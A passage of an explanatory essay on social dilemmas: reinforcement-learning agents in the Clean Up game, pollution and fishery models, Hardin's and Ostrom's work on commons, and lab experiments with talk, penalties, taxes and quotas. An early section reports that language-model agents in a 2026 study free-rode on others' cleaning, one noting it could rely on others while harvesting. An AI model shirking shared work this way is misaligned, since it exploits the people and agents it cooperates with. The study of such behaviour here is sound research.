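Purely selfish agents earned nothing. But agents did best when they counted others' rewards at half the value of their own, rather than equally. If every agent receives the same reward, each has trouble learning which of its own actions helped, and an agent can collect the reward while doing nothing.

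In this version of the game, apples grow only if at least three agents clean. An agent that cleans alone therefore gains nothing, and an agent does better to pick apples if enough others are already cleaning. In the two-factory lake, by contrast, the same choice is best whatever the neighbour does.

Selfish agents might fail because they never discover cleaning, or because they discover that it does not benefit them. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that helps to separate these explanations. The researchers trained one selfish agent with four imitators, which were rewarded for matching how much it cleaned. The selfish agent learned to clean, since the others would clean less if it stopped. The researchers then put several copies of this trained agent into the game without imitators and continued training.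 The copies had already learned to clean, but they soon did less of it, and the group's total reward fell.

Hughes and colleagues got better results by changing the agents' rewards. They penalized some agents for earning more than the others, a crude version of guilt. In groups of five such agents, two cleaned consistently and the group collected many apples. The penalty worked only if it came promptly. An agent that picks apples while others clean receives it immediately, whereas the loss of apples from a dirty river comes later and is harder to connect with its cause. Penalizing agents for earning less than others, a crude version of envy, did not help in Clean Up. It led agents to fine free-riders, but a fine does not in itself make cleaning more attractive.

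Language-model agents have a similar problem. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models in a harder version of Clean Up, where agents must also find out which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. Five copies of one model played five trials on the same map and could not talk to one another. Each could keep notes from one trial to the next but could not see the others' scores.

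The researchers measured how widely the agents shared the work with the *effective number of cleaners*, 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of all the cleaning. It is 5 if five agents clean equally and 1 if one agent does it all. For seven of the eight models, the number fell over the trials. A fall doesn't necessarily mean free-riding, since a team may benefit when some members specialise in cleaning. Teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 kept their total cleaning and returns high. But teams of OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol and three other models cleaned less and earned less in later trials. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

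When five different models played together, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. It earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained most. Its cleaning kept the river usable, and the mixed team collected more apples than any team of identical models except the Claude Opus 5.5 team. Each result comes from only three sampled maps and sets of rules, so the ranking of the models is less certain than the general pattern.

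### Does the model need an environment?

Estrela and colleagues argue that modelling the environment explicitly is crucial to understanding how such behaviour evolves, because different ways of acting on the environment can look the same in a model that leaves it out, and these differences affect what organisms do.

The sign arithmetic supports the first premise, since a pair of depleters and a pair of polluters each have four negative effects. A payoff table doesn't show the difference either. In the two-factory table, dumping saves the factory that does it 3 and costs each factory 2. If a factory instead gained 3 by drawing extra water, and the lower lake cost each factory 2, the table would be identical.

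Estrela and colleagues support the second premise with the example of movement. Organisms that deplete a sugar grow better where there is more of it, so they should leave places where its concentration is low, whereas organisms that pollute with an acid grow better where there is less of it, so they should leave places where its concentration is high. The paper illustrates these theoretical predictions with sketched trends rather than measurements.

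The contrast between polluters and depleters also depends partly on which substance we track. A factory that produces waste uses up clean water, so we could call it either one. It would move away from the same dirty places whether we mapped waste or clean water. *P. veronii* is likewise a depleter if we track acid and a polluter if we track ammonia. A model with no environment could still predict that both polluters and depleters will move away from crowds, because crowds harm them.

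But such a model cannot predict how an organism will fare in a place that others have left. The sugar there may have been replenished while the waste remains, or the waste may have washed away while the sugar is still gone. To predict which organisms will settle there, we need to know what the earlier occupants changed and how quickly those changes fade. So the second premise holds when organisms can move and the state of the environment does not depend only on who is there now.

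Estrela and colleagues accept that models can sometimes leave the environment out. They mention well-mixed habitats, direct contact between cells, and factors that change quickly in response to the organisms that produce them. Brown and Taddei (2007), in *The Durability of Public Goods*, examined the role of speed mathematically. Let p be the share of cooperators in a population and e the amount of a public good. Cooperators produce the good at rate c, and it decays at rate u:

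de/dt = cp − ue

If the rates c and u are equal and large, e soon settles at p. We can then use the number of cooperators as a measure of the public good and drop e from the model. If both rates are small, e reflects what cooperators did in the past, and dropping e can give the wrong answer.

One of Brown and Taddei's examples is a stag hunt in which cooperators do better than defectors only if the level of the shared good, e, is above 0.5. If e always equals the share of cooperators, p, cooperation should take over from any starting share above one half. But if 90% of the population cooperates and none of the good exists yet, the outcome depends on how fast the good builds up. Cooperators soon have the advantage if it builds up quickly, but if it builds up slowly, they do worse than defectors for so long that they disappear before it can help them. A durable good can also benefit a later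 generation that did nothing to produce it.

### Replacing a pollution stock with a price

Speed is not the only reason for leaving the environment out. A slow-changing stock can drop out as well, if its effects simply add up. Suppose that agents share a stock of pollution, X. From one round to the next the stock keeps a share d of its pollution, and the agents add a total of A units:

Xₜ = dXₜ₋₁ + Aₜ

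In every round, each agent pays k for each unit in the stock. A unit dumped today therefore costs each agent k today. Next round a share d of the unit is left and costs each agent kd. With a discount factor of b (written γ earlier), that is worth kbd today. The round after that adds k(bd)², and so on. The total cost to each agent is

k + kbd + k(bd)² + … = k/(1 − bd).

If k = 0.5, b = 0.95 and d = 0.8, the costs in the first four rounds are about 0.50, 0.38, 0.29 and 0.22. The total over all rounds is 0.5/(1 − 0.76), or about 2.08, and two-thirds of it falls in those four rounds.

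We can now remove the stock from the model and charge every agent 2.08 at the moment anyone dumps a unit. Each agent's total payoff stays the same, apart from the cost of the initial pollution. No one can change that cost, so it does not affect which choice is best. If the damage begins a round after the dumping, we multiply the charge by b, which gives about 1.98.

For two factories that each save 3 by dumping one unit, the table becomes:

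| | B treats | B dumps |
|---|---|---|
| **A treats** | 0, 0 | −2.08, 0.92 |
| **A dumps** | 0.92, −2.08 | −1.17, −1.17 |

This is a social dilemma, almost the same as the one on the original lake. We would have missed it if we had counted only the first round's damage of 0.5, because two factories that both dumped would each seem to save 3 and lose 1, making dumping look good for everyone. We can leave the environment out of the table only after we have worked out how it changes the cost.

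Radner and Dutta, in *A Strategic Analysis of Global Warming*, model climate change as a game in which countries add to a stock of greenhouse gases in a shared atmosphere. They found that countries emit more than is jointly best for them. On our lake, the 2.08 that falls on the neighbour is the externality that a dumper ignores.

The shortcut still works if agents differ in how much the pollution harms them or how heavily they discount the future, since we can calculate a separate charge for each. It fails in several other cases:

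- **The damage isn't proportional to the stock.** If one more unit does little harm in a clean lake but a lot in a dirty one, there is no single charge per unit.
- **The rate of recovery depends on the stock.** A badly polluted lake may lose its ability to break down waste, so d changes as the stock grows.
- **The benefit of acting depends on the stock.** An hour of fishing brings in less when there are fewer fish. Brown and Taddei's public good follows an equation much like the one for X, but it can't be dropped when it changes slowly, because it affects how well cooperators do relative to defectors.
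- **The users or the time horizon change.** Bacteria die, agents leave, and a unit dumped in the final round costs only k because there are no later rounds.

The bacterial cultures do not meet several of these conditions, since growth does not change linearly with pH and the population that changes the pH may die out. Clean Up does not meet them either, because no apples grow above a certain level of waste, so removing one patch from a full river may bring no benefit.

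The calculation also assumes that agents count the whole future cost of dumping. A learning agent may connect dumping only with the damage it sees in the same round, and so act as if each unit dumped cost it 0.5 rather than 2.08. If dumping a unit saved it 1, it would pollute even a lake it had to itself, and end up worse off. As with the agents that ate red mushrooms, the cause would be poor learning rather than a conflict of interests.

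## How the cost of one choice is divided among all users, and whether ruin must follow

When one of two factories dumps waste in the lake they share, it bears half of the damage. If there were ten factories, it would bear a tenth. As more users share a resource, less of each loss falls on the user who caused it, which weakens the reason to hold back. A single-period model, in which nothing carries over, isolates this effect.

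### Why five crews fish more than one

Suppose n crews fish the same water. Crew i puts in effort xᵢ, and X is the crews' total effort. Each unit of effort earns 12 − X after costs, because more fishing leaves less for every crew to catch. Crew i therefore gains xᵢ(12 − X), and the crews together gain X(12 − X). This total is highest at X = 6, where each unit earns 6 and the group gains 36. Economists call this level of use the *social-planner benchmark*.

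If five crews share that effort equally, each puts in 1.2 units and gains 7.2. If one crew then adds a whole unit, total effort rises to 7 and every unit earns 5 instead of 6. The crew that expanded gains 2.2 × 5 = 11, which is 3.8 more than before. Each of the other four drops to 1.2 × 5 = 6, so together they lose 4.8, and the group is worse off by 1.

How far will each crew go? A small increase in effort earns crew i 12 − X per unit. It also costs the crew xᵢ, because the return falls on all the effort it was already making. The crew stops expanding when the two are equal:

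12 − X = xᵢ

The same increase costs the other crews X − xᵢ, an externality that crew i ignores. Every crew faces the same condition, so each puts in X/n. Substituting this for xᵢ gives the Nash equilibrium:

X = 12n/(n + 1)

The total gain is then 144n/(n + 1)².

| Crews | Total effort | Gain per unit of effort | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
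| 8 | 10.7 | 1.3 | 14.2 |
| Very many | towards 12 | towards 0 | towards 0 |

A crew that has the water to itself bears the whole loss from extra fishing, so it fishes the amount that brings the greatest gain. Two crews together miss out on a ninth of the possible gain, and five miss out on almost half.

We can check this against Dawes's conditions by letting two crews choose between 3 units, half of the best total, and 4 units, the equilibrium amount. If both choose 3, each gains 18. If both choose 4, each gains 16. If they differ, the crew with 4 gains 20 and the other gains 15. Each crew gains more by choosing 4 whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. But when crews can choose any amount, no single amount is best against every choice the others might make. For example, if one crew puts in 8 units, the other does best with only 2.

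### Gordon's lost surplus

With open access, as in Gordon's fishery, newcomers keep joining until they can gain nothing by it. In this model that happens at X = 12, where the whole surplus of 36 is gone.

This need not make the crews destitute. Costs here include what they could have earned in other work, so at X = 12 they still earn as much as they would elsewhere. The fish may survive too, since the catch must still be large enough to pay for the boats and labour. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) quotes a review of fisheries research that distinguishes the two outcomes: economic overfishing "may also lead to ecological overfishing". Whether it does depends on how fast the fish breed, so a one-period model cannot predict it.

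### Hardin's argument and its premises

Hardin concluded, more bleakly, that the users of a pasture open to all are trapped and will destroy it. His argument depends on five premises, each open to objection.

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| Access is open, so anyone may bring animals. | A pasture can be hard to close and still have rules about who uses it. |
| The gain from an extra animal goes to its owner. | Users can attach duties to the gain, for example by making those who take more water do more of the repairs. |
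| All users share the loss. | If there are few users, much of the loss falls on whoever causes it. |
| Users cannot bind themselves to hold back. | They can talk, make rules and punish those who break them. |
| Each user looks only to its own gain. | Many people keep promises and pay to punish others, even at a loss to themselves. |

The premises about access, gain and loss give users an incentive to overuse the pasture. The other two rule out ways of escaping that incentive, so the argument fails wherever either of them is false. Even if all five hold, they show only that people will overuse the pasture. The conclusion that they will destroy it also requires the premise that the grass cannot recover from that much grazing.

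Ostrom mainly attacked the premise that users cannot bind themselves to rules. Herders and fishers can meet, unlike the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma, whom the investigators deliberately keep apart. She argued that people can change their situation in some cases and not in others, so nobody can conclude from logic alone that they are trapped. Many readers of Hardin had also assumed that nobody owned such resources, and concluded that governments had to impose rules from outside.

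Evidence also suggests that people are not purely self-interested. Ostrom's *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* describes an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt with people who fish an open-access lake in Brazil. 87% of them contributed in the first round of a public goods game. Those who gave more in the game also fished with wider-meshed nets, which let young fish escape and grow.

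### What users do in the field

Researchers working with Ostrom read more than 500 case studies to find out how often people organise themselves, and kept those with enough detail to compare. These covered 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Of the fishing groups, 33 had informal rules about who could fish in a particular place and how much they could take. The other 11 had no organisation. Of 25 farmer-managed irrigation systems, 18 performed well, a higher share than among government-managed ones. We can't infer from this how often users succeed in general, since the sample contains only places that earlier scholars had chosen to study.

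In every system that users had organised themselves, they had decided who could use the resource, how to divide it, and how to watch for and punish violations. The researchers found no case of a *grim trigger*, a strategy in which one violation ends cooperation for good. Theorists often use this threat to explain cooperation in repeated games, but in a shared environment, carrying it out would punish everyone, including those who kept the rules.

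Ostrom first tried to identify the particular rules that made systems last. She gave up because they differed too much from place to place. The cases contained 27 kinds of rule about who could enter and 112 about what users could do. She looked instead for broader features that lasting systems had and failed ones lacked, and called them *design principles*. The version in Ostrom has eight:

1. Users know who may use the resource and where it ends.
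2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more bear more of the costs.
3. Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors watch both the users and the resource, and are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start very low and rise for repeat offenders.
6. Users can settle conflicts quickly and cheaply nearby.
7. The government recognises their right to make rules.
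8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, governance has several layers.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later examined over 100 studies of these principles. Two-thirds of the studies confirmed that most of the principles were present in robust systems and absent from failed ones. This correlation doesn't prove that adopting the principles would rescue a failing system, because the conditions that help users adopt them might also help the system directly.

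In Nepal, farmers who govern their own irrigation systems build canal intakes from mud, trees and stones, while many government systems use more advanced engineering. Wai Fung Lam compared 150 irrigation systems, controlling for differences such as size and terrain. Ostrom reports that the farmer-governed systems did better on physical condition, water supply and harvests. Later work with 229 systems confirmed this advantage.

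### When making rules is worth the trouble

Making rules also has a cost. Ostrom compares what each user expects to gain from new rules with the costs of agreeing on them, changing how one works, and monitoring and upkeep. If the costs exceed the gain for every user, no one makes new rules.

In the fishing model, moving from the equilibrium to the best total benefits each crew by 36/n − 144/(n + 1)².

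| Crews | 2 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extra gain for the group** | 4 | 16 | 29.5 | 34.6 |
| **Extra gain per crew** | 2 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.35 |

Suppose new rules cost each crew 1. A group of five or twenty crews would gain by making them, but a group of a hundred would not, even though it wastes the most. This assumes a resource of fixed size; a larger one could justify the cost to each user.

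Many other conditions affect the comparison. Users gain little from organising if the resource is still plentiful or already beyond repair. Organising is easier if they can readily tell what state the resource is in, if its yield is predictable, and if they trust one another. Users who depend on the resource for their living and expect to stay have more to gain than those who can exhaust it and move on.

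Jagers and colleagues argue that spontaneous cooperation becomes less likely as problems grow larger. When there are many actors, they can't watch one another directly, and they often negotiate through representatives, who may put their own interests first. Jagers and colleagues therefore expect most large problems to need a third party, such as a state or a trade association.

The evidence on the effect of group size alone is mixed. In *Smaller Saami Herding Groups Cooperate More in a Public Goods Experiment* (Thomas, Næss and colleagues, 2016), 30 reindeer herders in northern Norway received vouchers for five litres of petrol in each of two games. They could keep the petrol or give some to a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. The median gift was 3 litres when the pot was for the herder's own cooperative group and 0 when it was for everyone taking part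 in the district.

The herding groups had between 14 and 76 members. If all members shared the pot, each litre given would return 0.107 litres to the giver in the smallest group and 0.020 in the largest. Herders gave more where this return was higher. But members of a herding group also work together, while the district is mainly an administrative area, so the gap between the two games may reflect familiarity as well as size. Thomas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of public goods games in 18 countries that found no statistically significant effect of group size.

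### Talk and penalties in the laboratory

Field cases differ in many ways at once, but researchers can change one condition at a time in the laboratory. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested agreements alone, penalties alone, and the two together.

Their basic game follows the fishing model. In each round, eight people each receive tokens, which they can invest either at a fixed return or in a common resource whose return depends on everyone's investment. The group does best if its members put a total of 36 tokens into the resource. At the Nash equilibrium, each person puts in 8 tokens, or 64 in all, which yields 39% of the best possible surplus. The formula above gives the same figures if we set n = 8 and replace the 12 with 72.

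Ostrom gives the average yields from this series of experiments as percentages of the best possible surplus. The results below are for players with 25 tokens each, who could do a lot of damage:

| Treatment | Yield | Yield after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk and no penalties | 21% | 21% |
| Penalties only | 37% | 9% |
| One chance to talk | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
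| One chance to talk, with penalties that the experimenters imposed | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then a vote in favour of penalties | 93% | 90% |

When players could not talk, they did even worse than the predicted equilibrium. The average amount they chose approached the equilibrium in later rounds, but hardly any individual chose the equilibrium amount. When players had only 10 tokens each, repeated talk raised the yield from 34% to 99%. Ostrom compares these players to farmers who cut trees with handsaws, and players with 25 tokens to farmers with chainsaws, who have more to gain by breaking an agreement.

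In standard game theory, talk should make no difference here, because nobody enforces the promises. Talk may simply help players work out the best total. Robert Moir tested this in a separate experiment by telling players what that total was. They used less of the resource in the next round, then returned to their earlier level of use. Talk also lets people make promises, see whether the group keeps them, and scold those who don't.

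Penalties alone raised the yield but cost more than they gained. Players paid a fee to fine others, mostly those who had invested heavily. They imposed far more fines than theory predicts, and a few seemed to be revenge. The best result came from groups that talked and then voted to adopt penalties. They broke their agreements only 4% of the time, so they rarely had to pay fines. But groups willing to adopt penalties may have been more cooperative from the start.

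Later experiments support letting users talk more strongly than they support penalties. In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, Janssen and colleagues (2010) used a simulated resource that was spread over space and grew back, so players also had to decide where and when to harvest. Talking greatly improved the groups' results, and the benefit lasted after they could no longer talk. Fines alone did not increase the harvest.

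Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, reached a similar result in a game where costs and benefits do not rise in proportion to contributions. Penalties did not increase cooperation or yield, whether or not players could also make agreements, although penalties had worked in simpler games. Non-binding agreements worked much better and made penalties unnecessary. One possible reason is that in the simpler games everyone should contribute everything, so it is obvious who is holding back. When the best contribution is only part of what a player has, players may need to agree on a fair share before they can punish anyone sensibly.

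Researchers can compare designs like these across the wider literature using *The Cooperation Databank* (Spadaro, Tiddi and colleagues, 2022), a catalogue of 2,636 studies with 356,283 participants. It records details such as who imposes a punishment and how much it costs.

### Who did it?

In the experiments that allowed talking, players learned the group's total after each round but not who had invested what, so if the total was too high, they could only scold the group as a whole. To test penalties, the experimenters had to display each player's investment.

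Like the factory that finds dirty water at its intake, a fishing crew with a poor catch often can't tell who is responsible. It may not even know how much everyone fished in total, because a poor catch can result from too much fishing or from a bad year for fish. If fish stocks vary enough naturally, a crew that cheats can always blame natural conditions.

McKee and colleagues, in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, studied what happens when people can see who does what. In their experiment, 120 people played Clean Up in 24 groups of five. Each group played seven two-minute games in which players were identifiable and seven in which they were anonymous, and half of the groups played the identifiable games first. In the identifiable games, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned.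 In the anonymous games, all the other players appeared lavender, and each person saw only their own bar. Players earned half a penny per point.

The incentives resembled those of the fishing model in reverse. Players who cleaned one unit more than their group's average collected about one apple fewer than the average player. But groups that cleaned one unit more per person collected 3.7 more apples per person. One of Dawes's conditions did not quite hold, because a lone cleaner collected 150 apples on average, more than the 110 that players got when everyone defected. Players gained by free-riding only when others were cleaning. A lone free-rider then collected about 466 apples, compared with 372 for players in fully cooperative groups.

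Groups cleaned significantly more in the identifiable games and earned more as a result. They also took turns at the river more often, and the groups that did this most tended to earn most. They did not divide the river into territories, though that could also have worked. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, suggest turn-taking is easier to discover than territories. A player in the orchard who sees someone leave the river can expect apples to become scarce soon unless another player goes to clean.

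The experiment changed several things at once. Colours let players recognise one another, and the bars showed a public tally. Players could also fine each other, giving up 4 points to take 40 from someone else, and fining the right person is easier when everyone is identifiable. So the effect may come from concern for reputation, fear of fines, or better coordination.

To see whether a concern for reputation would be enough, McKee and colleagues trained 120 learning agents for each condition. Besides points for apples, each agent received an internal reward:

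rᵢ = −α × (how far its cleaning falls below the group's average) − β × (how far it rises above the average)

Only one of the two terms applies at a time. On average α was about 2.7 and β about 0.18, so an agent lost about 15 times as much by cleaning too little as by cleaning too much. In the anonymous condition, agents received information about others' cleaning only when the others were nearby. Like people, the agents cleaned more, took turns more and earned higher returns when everyone was identifiable.

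A concern for reputation can therefore produce the pattern, but people may have had other motives. The researchers had also built in the knowledge that cleaning earns a good reputation. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues point out that most earlier models of cooperation in Clean Up would not predict any effect of anonymity. An agent that dislikes unequal rewards, for example, responds to how rewards are spread across the group and does not need to know which player received them.

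### Taxes, quotas and monitoring

Governments and users' associations can reduce total effort in several ways. In the model with five crews, they need to bring it down from 10 to 6.

A tax of t on each unit of effort reduces what a unit earns to 12 − X − t. The equilibrium becomes

X = (12 − t)n/(n + 1),

which equals 6 if t = 6(n − 1)/n. For five crews, the right tax is 4.8. At the best total, this is also the rate at which extra effort by one crew harms the other four, so the tax makes each crew pay for the loss it would otherwise ignore. A crew with the water to itself harms nobody else, and its tax is 0.

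The tax restores the full gain of 36, but the crews keep only 7.2 in total and the other 28.8 goes to the tax authority. Without the tax they would have shared 20, so they have good reason to oppose it unless they get money back. If the authority divides the revenue equally among them, each crew ends up with 7.2, compared with 4 without the tax. Each crew then recovers a fifth of the tax on its own effort, so the rate must rise to 6 to have the same effect.

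A quota leaves the payoffs alone and limits each crew to 1.2 units. This gives the crews the whole 36 without any need to return revenue, but it also leaves the temptation in place. If the other four keep to their quotas, a crew that breaks its own does best with 3.6 units, which raises its gain from 7.2 to 12.96. An inspector who checks each crew with probability q and imposes a fine F deters a crew that cares only about its average payoff if

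qF > 5.76.

If the inspector checks one crew in 16, the fine must exceed 92, almost 13 times what a crew earns by obeying.

Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis tried that rate of inspection with villagers in Colombia who rely on local forests. Ostrom reports that people in five villages played a game in which they chose how much time to spend in the forest, and could discuss it face to face. In five other villages, the experimenters imposed a quota at the best level, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection and a private penalty. The villagers with the quota took more from the forest than those who could talk. Other researchers have also found that rules from outside can weaken people's willingness to cooperate. The result doesn't show that a quota would fail if it were strictly enforced or if the villagers had chosen it themselves.

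Quotas can also conflict with interests that the simple model leaves out. Thomas and colleagues describe government limits on reindeer herds in the Norwegian district they studied. A large herd is insurance against a bad winter, so cutting it increases the herder's risk as well as reducing income. Herders are also reluctant to cut their herds more than their neighbours do.

Monitoring affects a crew's effort only through the consequences it makes possible. By itself it leaves the formula unchanged, because a crew's most profitable effort is the same whether or not anyone watches. A tax on effort requires a count of each crew's effort, and a quota needs inspections frequent enough to make q large. Concern for reputation can also deter a crew from overfishing, much as a tax would, but only if its neighbours can tell when it overfishes.

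If a regulator can measure only the total, it can charge every crew 4.8 for each unit by which total effort exceeds 6. Each crew then faces the full cost of adding effort, and nobody pays as long as the total stays at 6. The weakness is that if one careless crew adds a unit, all five owe 4.8, including the four that kept to their share.

Someone also has to monitor the users, and each user would rather leave that to others. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Ostrom's work reports that monitoring and enforcement work better when insiders carry them out. Ostrom describes an irrigation model she developed with Franz Weissing, in which farmers take turns at the canal and can steal water. In some equilibria, monitoring is useless or even harmful. Farmers can keep theft in check only if the reward for catching a thief is large enough to make up for the effort of looking for one.

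## How a lasting resource passes costs on to later users

In the single-period model, five crews gave up almost half of the possible gain, but their catch did not affect the next season's fish. In a real fishery, a crew that overfishes leaves fewer fish to breed, so everyone who fishes the following year, including that crew, starts with a smaller stock.

### How a stock grows back

The growth model that Schaefer brought to fisheries economics is called *logistic*. In one year, a stock of S fish adds

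rS(1 − S/K),

where r is the growth rate when fish are scarce and K is the largest stock the water can support. A small stock adds few fish because there are few parents, and a nearly full one adds few because the fish compete for food. With K = 100 and r = 0.4, the yearly growth is:

| Stock | 10 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fish added** | 3.6 | 7.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 3.6 |

Growth peaks at rK/4 when the stock is half of K. Fishery scientists call this peak the *maximum sustainable yield* because it is the largest catch the stock can replace every year.

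A catch of 7.5 fish a year can continue indefinitely from a stock of 75 or 25, but only the larger stock can recover from a small loss under the same catch. If a bad winter reduces the larger stock from 75 to 70, it adds 8.4 fish a year, more than the crews take. If the smaller stock falls from 25 to 20, it adds only 6.4, and the same catch shrinks it further every year.

A stock can also run down when only one person uses it. Suppose a sole owner can catch fish at no cost and counts a fish next year as worth b fish now, where b is the discount factor. One more fish left in the water becomes 1 + r(1 − 2S/K) fish next year, so the owner stops fishing when

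b(1 + r(1 − 2S/K)) = 1.

With b = 0.9, this leaves 36 fish after each season rather than 50. If b is below 1/(1 + r), about 0.71 here, even the first few fish multiply too slowly to be worth waiting for, and the owner catches them all. Depletion alone is therefore not evidence of a social dilemma.

### The great fish war

Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, combined regrowth with rivalry between users. In their model, each season's stock equals the amount of fish left after the previous season, raised to a power a between 0 and 1. An unfished stock settles at 1. Each user values the logarithm of its catch, so a 1% larger catch adds the same value whatever the size of the catch, and discounts the future by a factor b per season. Levhari and Mirman assumed that users respond to the current stock, not to one another's past behaviour.

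Fishing costs nothing in this model and the price of fish has no effect, so the users affect one another only through the fish stock. We can work out in three steps how much fish they leave.

1. Suppose the stock is 1% larger today and every user takes a fixed share of it. This year's catch is then 1% larger, next year's is about a% larger, the one after that a²%, and so on. In units of a 1% larger catch today, the total value is 1 + ab + (ab)² + … = 1/(1 − ab).
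2. Let R be the fish left and c one user's catch. Leaving 1% more fish makes next year's stock a% larger, which is worth ab/(1 − ab) today. The user balances one more fish in the net against one more in the water, so 1/c = ab/((1 − ab)R), or R = c × ab/(1 − ab).
3. A planner applies this rule to the whole catch, which means leaving a share ab of the stock. Each of n independent users applies it to its own catch only. The total catch is then nc, and the share left is ab/(n − (n − 1)ab).

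*Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018) derives the same result for n users by a longer route. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.9, the stock and the yearly catch settle at these levels:

| Users | Share of the stock left | Steady stock | Total catch | Catch per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or a planner | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
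| 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The share left equals the steady stock only because a is 0.5. If five users followed the planner's rule, each would catch 0.05, about twice what each catches when acting independently.

If five users take over a stock that a planner has kept at 0.45, they catch 0.39 in the first year, compared with the planner's 0.25. This large first catch reduces what they can catch in every later year, and in the next three years they catch 0.22, 0.16 and 0.14.

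More patience would hardly help these users. Even if they valued next year's catch as much as this year's, five of them would leave only 17% of the stock, while a planner would leave 50%. A user who leaves a fish in the water knows that the others will take most of what it produces.

Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, showed how much depends on this response by the others. Suppose all users must announce their catches for every future year at the start and then stick to them. If one user leaves an extra fish, the others cannot take its offspring, because their catches are fixed. The saver gets the whole benefit, so everyone leaves as much as the planner would. No user gains by breaking its plan while the others keep to theirs, because any extra fish it takes reduce its own future catches.

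Amir and Nannerup suggest that regulators could collect such plans and enforce them. The result holds only if regrowth is predictable, because after a bad year there may be too few fish for everyone's plan. It also fails if the crews affect one another in other ways, such as by driving down the price of fish.

### When independent users still preserve a resource

The stock in the great fish war never disappears, however many users there are, because the model makes small stocks grow extremely fast. If only 0.01 is left, it becomes 0.1 a year later. To see when a resource might die out, we can suppose instead that whatever is left grows by the same percentage every year. This amounts to setting a = 1 in the formula for the share left. With b = 0.9, the stock survives only if it grows at least this fast:

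| Users | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share left** | 90% | 82% | 64% |
| **Growth needed per year** | 11% | 22% | 56% |

A stock that grows by 20% a year would thrive under a single owner and dwindle to nothing under two.

These results describe one equilibrium, in which everyone always takes a fixed share, but there can be others. In *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, Dutta and Sundaram (1993) studied games of this type in which users respond only to the current stock. They found that overuse need not follow, and gave an example in which independent users take too little. Something like this could happen if each user expects the others to take everything once the stock drops below a certain level. All of them then hold back to stay above that level, even if it is higher than the best stock. But Dutta and Sundaram also proved that the users' payoffs always fall short of the best possible,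 so a healthy stock does not show that people are using it well.

*Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* (Sorger, 1998) proves that a game over a sufficiently productive resource has infinitely many equilibria, including some in which the stock stays close to the efficient level for an arbitrarily long time before declining. If there are enough users, it is also an equilibrium for each of them to take as much as possible. Akao and Sorger (2012), in *On the sustainability of a common property resource*, showed that almost any path of resource use can be an equilibrium of some game. They take this as a reply to Hardin, whose story they think fits open access better than a resource with a fixed set of users.

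Their theorem is only that one can construct a game with suitable payoffs for each path, not that a given fishery could follow any path. Some of the games are also odd. In one example, a payoff next period counts for only about 1% as much as the same payoff now.

Users can do better if they respond to past behaviour as well as to the stock. In *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, Cave (1987) let the users of the great fish war agree on catches and threaten to return to independent fishing for good if anyone cheats. For two users with a = 0.5, this threat can support the planner's catches if b is above about 0.55. Patience therefore matters much more when users can make threats. But Ostrom and her fellow researchers never found this kind of threat, called a grim trigger, in the field.

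### When caring for the future removes the dilemma

Patience can remove a dilemma if others cannot use up what one agent preserves. For example, the two factories each save 3 by dumping a unit of waste in the lake, and every unit there costs each factory 0.5 per round. If 90% of the pollution remains from one round to the next, one unit costs each factory a total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9b).

| Discount factor b | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
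|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost to the dumper** | 1.35 | 1.79 | 2.63 | 3.45 |
| **Cost to both factories** | 2.70 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 6.90 |
| **Result** | both gain by dumping | dilemma | dilemma | treating pays |

At 0.95, the dumper's own share of the damage exceeds the 3 it saves by dumping, so it treats its waste whatever its neighbour does. The neighbour benefits from the cleaner water but cannot take it away, whereas a rival crew can take the fish that another crew leaves.

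In *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020) studied a stochastic game in which members of a group can cooperate to protect a prosperous environment, which may otherwise collapse and later recover. If the collapse is severe enough and far enough away, caring enough about the future can make cooperation the better choice. One possible reason the collapse must be far away is that a single agent's restraint does little to delay a collapse that is about to happen anyway.

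In large groups, cooperation depends on how much a collapse would hurt each member. Barfuss and colleagues found that the critical amount of harm per member approaches a fixed value as the group grows, and that this value does not depend on how productive the members' contributions are. They suggest that disagreement about the harm from climate change can therefore threaten cooperation, since people who expect little harm have less reason to cooperate.

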